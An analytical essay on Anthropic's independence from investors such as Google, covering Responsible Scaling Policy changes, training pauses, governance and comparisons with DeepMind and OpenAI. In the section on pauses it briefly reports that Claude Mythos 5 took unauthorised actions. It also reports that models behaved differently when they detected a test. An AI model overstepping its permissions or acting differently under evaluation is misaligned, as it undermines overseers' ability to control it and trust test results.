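Three days before Hegseth's deadline, Anthropic weakened a different safeguard. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptably low. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy this way. If a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards, Anthropic would have to stop, whatever its competitors did.

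Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional promise. Anthropic now promises to delay a model only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is right, which is much weaker than a duty to pause.

The February rewrite also added duties, and earlier revisions had loosened or tightened the policy in smaller ways. This table lists the main changes in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still the current version in early December.

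| Revision | What became looser | What became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full testing at least every six months instead of every three | A new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A new threshold for helping states develop weapons of mass destruction |
| May 2025 | The security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders | Nothing significant |
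| February 2026 | No more promise to stop regardless of competitors | Regular Risk Reports, public safety goals and some external review |
| April 2026 | Nothing significant | The Trust can request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
| July 2026 | The AI research threshold became narrower, and fewer employees were guaranteed the full Risk Report | Anthropic must disclose that it has removed material from a public report |

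Anthropic was loosening parts of the policy well before Google's largest investments. In May 2025, it relaxed a security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it sold under that standard. Anthropic said the main danger came from large numbers of users misusing a model, not from the few employees able to steal one. This may be right, but the timing invites suspicion even without pressure from investors.

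For example, suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace, but Claude's help with research doubled it back to normal. Claude's effect would be enormous, but Anthropic would not have met the threshold under the July wording because the overall pace had not risen. Anthropic argued that progress in this situation would probably continue at the same rate instead of accelerating. The narrower wording did not help Anthropic for long, since it announced in November that it had met the threshold.

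### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic defended the February change by arguing that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the companies with the weakest safeguards set the pace. It also argued that the careful company loses the advanced models it needs for safety research. According to Semafor, one executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

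A weakness in this argument is that, by Anthropic's own account, the situation "has not yet arisen", so the company gave up the promise before competition had made it impossible to keep. If a promise lapses whenever keeping it might put a company at a disadvantage, other companies have little reason to copy it. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many people now expected Anthropic to make some effort, but not to do anything that would "much interfere with business plans".

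Defenders can reply that the promise was never as firm as it looked. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. It is also more honest for a company to openly withdraw a promise it no longer expects to keep. That defence is reasonable, but if it is right, anyone who relied on the old promise was relying on Anthropic's continued willingness to keep it.

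The change was convenient for investors, because a company that might have to stop training at an unpredictable moment is a riskier investment, especially if it owes billions for computing whether or not it uses the chips. Anthropic also raised $30 billion that month. But no document or report shows that an investor asked for the change, and competition alone could plausibly explain it.

A rough calculation shows how little the change reveals. Suppose an observer initially thought there was a 20% chance that investors were pressing Anthropic to drop the promise. Suppose also that Anthropic had a 70% chance of dropping it under that pressure, and a 50% chance without it because of competition. Once Anthropic dropped the promise, the observer should put the chance that investors had been pressing for it at

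(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 26%

The probability that investor pressure played a role rises only from 20% to 26%. If Anthropic had only a 10% chance of dropping the promise without pressure, it would rise to 64%. These numbers are invented to illustrate that the argument depends mostly on how likely Anthropic was to make the change anyway.

Anthropic's theory of how it improves safety makes it harder to judge whether investors have influenced its decisions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's good practices because recruits and customers ask for them. Amodei thinks this works better when Anthropic is in the lead, though he admits that leading also speeds up the field. On this theory, selling more Claude is good for safety. An investor can therefore push for faster growth without arguing against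 the mission, and a manager who agrees may not feel any pressure.

### Pauses that Anthropic had not promised

In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would change who led the field without allowing the wider deliberation society needed. Quartz (2026) reported that a credible slowdown would require several leading developers in different countries to stop together and check on one another.

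Anthropic then paused some of its work anyway. It stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. It also stopped developing new product features and moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The teams had to meet security criteria before they could return to their old jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI had already disclosed a pause of its own, so Anthropic had less risk of falling behind than if it had paused alone.

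On 30 November Amodei announced another delay. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next major model from November to January, by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data.) Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees would move from making models more capable to projects such as alignment, the work of making AI act as people intend. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

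These pauses show that Anthropic will sometimes stop even when no rule requires it to. But they were short, while the old promise could have required it to stop for as long as its safeguards were inadequate, even for years.

The November delay probably has a real cost. If the next model would have added 20% to quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion, or $3.4 billion, postponing it for six of the quarter's 13 weeks would put off about

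3.4 × 6 ÷ 13 ≈ $1.6 billion

But Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Shareholders may have thought that better security would prevent an expensive accident, or that Anthropic was far enough ahead to wait. Either way, a decision that raises the share price is poor evidence that a company defies its shareholders. The delay is also poor evidence of independence from Google, because it gives Google's Gemini six more weeks to catch up.

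Anthropic announced the training delay ten days after its public offering closed. The offering had raised $81 billion before the underwriters' extra shares, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so Anthropic could afford a delay that it perhaps could not have afforded a year earlier. Money from investors can therefore give a company more freedom to be cautious, at least until it needs to raise more.

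### The call for a slowdown

Amodei has also asked governments to slow the whole industry. In September he proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that democratic governments work with industry to control the pace of AI, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In November he outlined a supporting law that would require risk assessments and independent testing, limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI, and block the training or release of models that became more capable without becoming safer. He still opposes a complete pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

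Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, backed the September call. Axios reported in December that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had also backed it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competition.

This criticism has some force, though the proposals could protect the public as well as Anthropic's position. A company earning $17 billion a quarter can pay for tests that a start-up might struggle to afford, and a limit on the pace of AI development imposed while Anthropic is near the front could help it stay there. But limits on the most capable models would restrict Anthropic before most of its competitors, and it has already started working with embedded evaluators, though no law requires it to.

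Other critics think Anthropic isn't slowing down nearly enough. Shortly before Anthropic's public offering, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

Asking for a law has little effect on Anthropic until a legislature passes one, so the essays are weaker evidence than the delayed training. They do make it less likely that investors dictate what Amodei says about speed. Hassabis supported the September call, so it did not put Anthropic in open conflict with Google. His support doesn't suggest that Google was behind the call, since the heads of other competitors supported it too.

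### Separating Google from everyone else

If Google had never bought shares in Anthropic, but had still made Gemini and rented out its chips, the Pentagon would have made the same demands. Other investors were so keen by February 2026 that Anthropic could probably have raised the money elsewhere, and it would have faced the same competition when it rewrote its policy. The summer's incidents would still have given Anthropic a reason to pause. Google's shares therefore don't seem to have made much difference in any of these cases.

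Google's influence as a competitor is easier to find than its influence as an investor. Gemini is one of the models that Anthropic feared would pull ahead if it alone stopped development, and Google's Pentagon contract made it easier for the government to exclude Claude. OpenAI and Musk's xAI had similar effects, and neither owns part of Anthropic.

The US government applied the most obvious pressure, with a public demand, a deadline and a penalty, and Anthropic refused. Employees and many customers encouraged it to refuse. Customers can also discourage caution, because they may leave if a competitor's model is better, and an executive who fears losing them will hesitate to delay a release for long.

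Pressure from investors as a group is much harder to separate from this fear of losing customers. Anthropic needs revenue and investment to pay for its computing, and falling behind OpenAI or Google would endanger both. When its managers decided in February that they could no longer promise to stop alone, they may not have known how much of their reasoning was about safety and how much was about money.

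Internal documents could help answer this question, for example by showing whether Anthropic started drafting the new policy before it began negotiating the February funding round, or whether any investor saw a draft. Google's documents might be especially informative, because if its right to be consulted on significant business issues was still in force, Anthropic may have had to discuss the rewrite with Google before publishing it. Neither company has said whether they discussed it.

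## Can a safety-focused lab stay independent on big technology companies' money?

A safety-focused lab can stay independent of any single technology company, but it can't train the most advanced models without relying on the few companies that own enough chips. Anthropic thinks this is worth the risk, because a lab without such models would have little influence over how others build theirs. Different critics blame the money, the founders' power, the stock market or the race between labs. DeepMind and OpenAI both took money from a large technology company earlier, and at both, formal safety arrangements gave way to whoever controlled the budget, the staff or the chips.

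### Anthropic's reasons for taking the money

Anthropic expects somebody to build very powerful AI, and wants careful developers to be among the leaders when that happens. Its researchers need advanced models to study the dangers such models pose, and the chips for them cost tens of billions of dollars a year. A spokesperson quoted in Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) said the company still hopes to create the "Race to the Top" that Amodei describes.

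Investors who shared Anthropic's worries could not have paid for all this. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds research on existential risks, led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested about $500 million in 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. FTX went bankrupt that November, and in 2024 its administrators sold the Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion, partly to an Abu Dhabi fund. Sympathetic investors are therefore an unreliable protection too, because their shares can be sold to people who don't share their concerns.

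Google first invested in Anthropic within months of FTX's collapse. Anthropic was then worth about $5 billion, according to The Next Web's *Google is investing up to $40 billion*, so Google's $300 million was a large sum for it.

The problem with Anthropic's argument is that it has no obvious limit. If safety work requires staying near the front, and competitors spend more every year, then the argument justifies $300 million in 2023, $900 billion of commitments in 2026, and any larger sum later. Anthropic's own spending also gives its competitors a reason to spend more. When Anthropic announced its April chip agreement with Google and Broadcom, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said it was buying so much capacity to support customer growth and keep Claude at the frontier (Anthropic, 2026). Neither reason is safety research, although Anthropic would say that both help to pay for it.

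Some former allies have stopped believing the argument. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI and co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit the company in September over safety concerns. The protesters wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously, and that ban would apply to Anthropic regardless of who owned its shares.

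Researchers can also study an advanced model without training one. METR, which owns no frontier model, did so when it measured how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. But METR needed Anthropic's permission and could only recommend changes. Anthropic's argument is stronger for building safer models than for finding out how dangerous models are.

### Does safety sell?

Taking investors' money matters less if safety is also profitable. Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, makes the best case that it often is at Anthropic. Its largest customers are businesses such as banks, insurers and drugmakers, which want a model that behaves predictably. He contrasts this with Elon Musk's xAI, which relies heavily on advertising and so gains when people spend longer talking to its chatbot. Anthropic has promised to keep advertising out of Claude.

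Customers give Anthropic a commercial reason to reduce the risks they face themselves. A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't leak its clients' records. But it gains almost nothing from a safeguard that stops a stranger from using the same model to design a virus, and a drugmaker may dislike that safeguard if it blocks legitimate research. The market therefore rewards Anthropic much more for being reliable than for preventing a catastrophe that would mostly hurt people other than its customers.

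Gadinis sees a further weakness in how Anthropic monitors itself. In decades of corporate scandals, insiders knew about the problem well before outsiders did, and customers can't reward precautions they can't check. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that its monitoring does not cover every deployment.

Competition may make customers less patient with safeguards. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told the Associated Press that Chinese models anyone can download may answer requests that Claude refuses, and she wondered whether American labs would then rethink their limits. A lab with no outside investors would also be tempted to loosen its safeguards if it depended on sales.

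### Can unusual rules survive large profits?

Several governance scholars doubt that Anthropic's structure can resist the influence of this much money. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, two economists, described one way in which companies lose their principles, and called it "amoral drift". Suppose a woman owns 1,000 shares in a company that spends heavily to keep a river clean. A bidder who plans to stop the spending offers $10 a share above the market price, so she would gain $10,000 by selling. She would happily give up $50,000 to save the river. But with so many other shareholders, there may be only a 1 in 10,000 chance that her shares decide the outcome, so refusing the offer is worth just

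$50,000 ÷ 10,000 = $5

to her. She sells, and so do thousands of others who also care about the river. Managers who see this coming may cut the spending themselves to keep the bidder away.

Anthropic's structure prevents a hostile bidder from outvoting the founders or replacing the directors whom the Trust elects. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, nevertheless predicts that Anthropic and OpenAI will drift towards profit. Both companies took power away from shareholders, but they still depend on what the chapter calls "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who are hard to replace and own a large claim on the company's future profits.

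Google fits this description closely because it supplies chips, sells Claude and owns shares. Anthropic's employees fit it too. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the combined equity of its 5,300 staff at $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each, or about $17 million if the total includes the founders' shares. A safety decision that lowered the share price by 10% would cost the average employee between $1.7 million and $4.4 million on paper.

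Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that these stakes could affect how staff think about risk. If a cautious decision hurts profits, the share price will fall and investors will have a reason to complain. He also worries that founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trustees in an argument over whether to delay a model for more tests.

Wealth could have the opposite effect. An employee with $17 million can resign over a safety decision without needing the salary, and non-founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading. But a rich employee who stays and wins the argument has much more money to lose. Amodei promised at the listing that Anthropic "will not bend to either business nor political pressure", and said its stronger finances would help it do the right thing. It's too early to tell whose prediction is better.

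### Influence without votes

The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that AI developers across the industry keep building larger models that need more computing power, so labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have to form partnerships with the companies that own data centres. On this view, Google could influence Anthropic without voting rights because Anthropic needs its computing power. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, raised similar concerns when it welcomed the FTC's inquiry into these partnerships (*Open Markets Applauds FTC Investigation into Big Tech’s Generative AI Partnerships*).

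When Google committed $40 billion to Anthropic in April 2026, The Next Web judged the five gigawatts of computing capacity more important strategically than the shares. It thought Google wanted Anthropic to depend so heavily on its chips that switching would become too expensive, and that the 15% cap on Google's ownership did not cover this kind of dependence. Axios expected AI labs to keep making such deals because they need the computing power.

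The Next Web also reported that Anthropic had turned down venture capital offers at valuations of $800 billion or more, because it preferred investors who could bring chips. Google's $10 billion bought about 2.6% of Anthropic in April. At an $800 billion valuation, the same money would have bought

10 ÷ 810 ≈ 1.2%

Anthropic may therefore have given Google more than twice as many shares as a venture capital firm would have received. That looks like a lot to give up for good relations with a supplier. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because Google and Anthropic signed their agreement in March, probably before some of the higher offers. And in May, Anthropic did accept a great deal of money from other investors at a $900 billion valuation.

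Much of this argument is about Anthropic's dependence on Google for chips. If Google sold all its shares, Anthropic would still owe Google Cloud at least $121.3 billion and run much of its work on TPUs. Refusing Google's investment would have done little to reduce that dependence unless Anthropic had also bought fewer chips.

The argument is also hard to test. Critics can call it dependence when Anthropic does what Google would like, and say the important test hasn't come yet when it doesn't. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms shows it can resist pressure, but that dispute didn't bring it into direct conflict with Google. A better test would be a decision plainly bad for Google, such as moving a large training run from TPUs to Amazon's chips, or publishing research that made Gemini look bad just before a launch.

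### Founders, trustees and the stock market

Other critics worry more about Anthropic's founders than about Google. KSL reports that the company has insulated itself from investors so it can pursue what it considers best for humanity. That arrangement also shields the founders from anyone who thinks they have misjudged what is best.

This concern is more serious if, as NPR reports, ending the Trust requires the agreement of all seven co-founders and a majority of the shareholders who have votes. The Financial Times had earlier reported an 85% requirement, so the offering may have changed the rule. Under the rule NPR describes, Google and Amazon could not vote on the matter, and investors could not end the Trust if even one founder objected.

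But the founders might find it fairly easy. They own about 1.68 billion of the roughly 8.6 billion Class A shares. If the majority means a majority of that class, the part of the other shares that they would need is

(4.3 − 1.68) ÷ (8.6 − 1.68) ≈ 38%

If their Class F shares count too, they already have 50.1% of the vote, and the seven of them could together abolish the main check on their own power without anyone else's votes.

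Taking votes away from the founders would create a different problem by giving other shareholders more control, so anyone who objects to the founders' control needs to say who should have it instead. The founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth and have spent years warning about AI, while an index fund bought its shares because Anthropic is large.

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School are wary of giving trustees power over a company. They accept the usual complaint that self-appointed guardians of a mission may do too little, but add that guardians may also do too much and hurt both investors and the mission. Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, an independent board received the power to protect its social mission. In 2021 the board announced that it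 would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever overrode the board the next year and gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, so the board's decision led to the outcome it had tried to prevent.

Unilever lost between $20 billion and $26 billion of market value in the following months, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). The boycott explains only part of that loss, because Unilever was also facing higher costs, and its shareholders reacted badly in January 2022 to its attempt to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business.

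Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because a large enough majority of investors could end the Trust. Fried called this a restraint on the trustees, who would back off if investors strongly objected. If NPR is right about the current terms, the trustees now have to avoid provoking the founders instead. Either way, fear of dismissal will restrain trustees whether their judgment is good or bad. Fried and Reiter also have only three companies to learn from, and nothing has gone badly wrong yet at the third, Anthropic.

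The stock market is the remaining possible source of pressure. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts that if OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot, analysts may call Anthropic slow and too safe, and quarterly earnings calls could become unpleasant. Public shareholders can't replace the board, but a falling share price lowers the value of employees' pay. Gadinis also expects a benefit, telling the Associated Press that far more people will now be asking Anthropic questions and that it will want to answer them to keep investors' trust. More disclosure would help outsiders notice pressure from Google, though it wouldn't prevent it.

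### What happened to DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. As part of the sale, Google promised DeepMind's founders that it would set up an ethics board and keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. Google never published the names of the board's members, so outsiders could not judge whether the board was doing its job.

DeepMind's founders later sought legal independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had spent years negotiating for it, and that one idea was a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups. They thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work from then on.

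Google held both the formal rights and the real power over DeepMind. It owned the whole company, so it could appoint the directors and set the budget. DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019 and earned nearly all its revenue from other parts of Alphabet. Its founders could threaten to resign, but they could not take the company with them or fund it themselves.

The promise about military use did not last either. DeepMind merged with Google's other main AI research team in 2023, and the combined group develops Gemini. The contract Google signed in April 2026 lets the Pentagon use Google's models for any lawful purpose on classified systems.

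Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, may have more influence over AI safety at Google than he would at a small independent lab that couldn't afford to train large models. He now leads AI research for all of Google, and he publicly supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. But any such influence lasts only as long as Google keeps him in the job.

Anthropic kept the control that DeepMind's founders gave up when they sold their company to Google. Google can't appoint Anthropic's directors, cut its budget or rewrite its charter, and Anthropic has large revenues and other suppliers. DeepMind's founders tried to negotiate their independence after the sale, when they had little left to offer, whereas Anthropic put its protections in place while investors were still competing to fund it. Anthropic's position would be closest to DeepMind's if it ran short of cash and asked Google to rescue it,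 because Google could then demand the rights it does not have today.

### What happened at OpenAI

Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion by 2023, but it had no seat or vote on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. When that board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, Microsoft found out minutes before everyone else and had no legal power to reverse the decision.

By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleague who wanted to follow him. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to go. Their threat was more credible than most threats to resign because they could continue the same work at Microsoft, which owned the data centres and had a licence to use much of OpenAI's technology. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said soon afterwards that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them".

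The employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. They had been about to sell some of their shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and his dismissal put that sale in doubt. Other investors pressed for his return too. The board still had all the legal powers it had held on Friday, but using them to keep Altman out would have left it in charge of a company with almost no employees.

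So the power lay with the staff and with Microsoft's ability to employ them, and each would have been much weaker alone. If Microsoft hadn't offered to hire them, the employees would have had to find another company with enough chips. Microsoft had a licence to the technology but needed the employees because few of its own people fully understood it.

It's less clear that investors defeated a safety decision. Fried and Reiter say safety was apparently part of the reason for the dismissal, and argue that OpenAI may have become less safe because cautious directors and researchers left afterwards. But Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review found the decision resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. The episode is good evidence that a board can lose to a supplier with no votes, but weaker evidence about what happens when a board tries to stop a dangerous model.

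In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and appoints all its directors, while Microsoft received about 27%. According to Fried and Reiter, the directors must ignore investors' interests on safety and security issues, which is a stronger rule than Anthropic's duty to balance those interests against others. The Foundation's safety committee can also halt a release.

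Fried told Gioino that the new arrangement repeats the old danger, because the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than their predecessors were. He doubts they'll do anything drastic soon, since Altman chose the current board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, worries about the opposite. She told Stokel-Walker that many Foundation directors also sit on the commercial board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". One exception is Paul Christiano, a former trustee of Anthropic's Trust, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and is only an observer on the commercial board. Neither criticism addresses the problem that defeated the directors in 2023, which is that a legal power to halt a release won't prevent employees from leaving if they think the directors have used it badly.

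A lab can become less dependent on its first backer, as OpenAI did with Microsoft, but mostly by making deals with that backer's competitors. Under the 2025 agreement, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and The Next Web reported that Amazon had invested up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

If the Trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei over a safety dispute and most of Anthropic's staff sided with him, Google and Amazon could each offer them jobs and chips, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's staff. Published accounts do not mention a licence that would let Google continue developing Claude on its own, so the staff would have to start again with Gemini or train a new model. Google would gain some excellent researchers but could lose much of the value of its $147 billion stake. It would probably prefer to have Amodei reinstated, and threatening to hire his colleagues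 would help it achieve that.

In that dispute Google would side with the founders. OpenAI's experience therefore supports Tallarita's fear of an alliance against the trustees more than it supports the idea that Google could force a decision on everyone at Anthropic.

Here are the three cases together.

| | DeepMind, 2014 to 2021 | OpenAI, November 2023 | Anthropic, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
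| Main backer's formal rights | Google owned the whole company | Microsoft had no vote or board seat | Google and Amazon have no general vote or board seat |
| Main safety arrangement | Ethics board and a promise about military use | Nonprofit board with power to dismiss the chief executive | Trust that elects a majority of directors |
| Source of money | Almost entirely Google | Mostly Microsoft | Customers, public shareholders and several technology companies |
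| Source of computing | Google | Microsoft | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX and others |
| Who won the dispute | Google | Altman, the staff and Microsoft | No comparable dispute so far |

### What the alternatives would cost

Raising money from more and smaller investors is the easiest alternative, and Anthropic has already begun. SAN expected the public offering to make it less reliant on companies such as Google and Amazon, and the $93.5 billion sale was almost three times Google's total investment. Replacing Google altogether would be much harder. Google's 1.77 billion shares are more than one and a half times the number sold in the whole public offering, and the buyers' money would go to Google instead of Anthropic. Small investors also don't supply chips, so Anthropic would spend much of their money with the same suppliers. Relying on public investors also means focusing more on quarterly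 results.

Public money would avoid that pressure, but a lab of Anthropic's size would need a great deal of it. Anthropic owes its suppliers $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026. The US National Science Foundation, which supports research across most of the sciences, has a budget of around $9 billion a year. A government could run a smaller lab for less, though by Anthropic's reasoning such a lab would fall behind and lose its influence.

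In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a public fund that would receive half the shares of large AI companies, according to Axios. If Anthropic issued the fund as many new shares as already exist, Google's stake would fall from 13.4% to 6.7%. Anthropic would receive no cash, so it would need Google's chips and money as much as before. Existing shareholders would bear the cost, and investors might offer less for shares in future AI companies if they expected to lose half their stake.

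A public fund would make the government a very large shareholder, which would not guarantee independence. The Pentagon put the most direct pressure on Anthropic in 2026. The fund would need strong protection from politicians to avoid giving the next defense secretary another way to make demands.

Testing is much cheaper to fund than a lab. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an excise tax on data centres at about the same time. A 1% tax on Anthropic's $70.7 billion would raise about $700 million a year, enough to pay many independent evaluators. Suppliers would presumably pass most of the tax on to Anthropic through higher prices.

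A lab could also grow more slowly and spend only what it earns. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of about $0.6 billion, so its costs were about $17.6 billion. Computing accounted for $9.9 billion, leaving about $7.7 billion for staff and everything else. If revenue and those other costs stayed the same, Anthropic could spend

17.0 − 7.7 = $9.3 billion

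on computing each quarter without outside money. That is about $37 billion a year, a little over half of the $70.7 billion it owes.

Slower growth would have been much cheaper in 2023, before Anthropic signed contracts that make it pay for chips whether or not it uses them. It could still sign fewer new ones, but that would mean fewer customers, smaller models and perhaps the loss of its place among the leaders, which is the basis of its argument for taking the money. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI would apparently each like to slow down if the other company does too. Anthropic argued in June that a slowdown would need its competitors to join in. Altman described the competition to an audience in November as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called for more caution, according to NPR.

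Regulation could make that possible. In the earlier example, Anthropic loses $5 billion by holding back a dangerous model for three months. Suppose customers move $3 billion of that spending to Gemini or ChatGPT and put off or cancel the other $2 billion. If the law required every lab to pass the same tests, Google and OpenAI would have to hold back equally dangerous models, and Anthropic might keep most of the $3 billion. Google also couldn't usefully press Anthropic to release a model that the law prohibited.

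*Avoiding AI catastrophe is ‘beyond corporate governance’* (Hinks, 2023) reports a Harvard expert's view that companies' own governance cannot handle catastrophic risks from AI. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, argues that outside regulation remains important and warns against letting corporations undermine it.

Regulation has drawbacks too. If start-ups can't afford the tests, the industry could end up with even fewer companies. Gadinis points out that AI companies understand their technology better than regulators, who usually act late. A rule written for last year's models could require expensive tests for harmless products and fail to cover dangerous ones. And a law in one country would not stop developers elsewhere from taking the customers that its own labs had to turn away.
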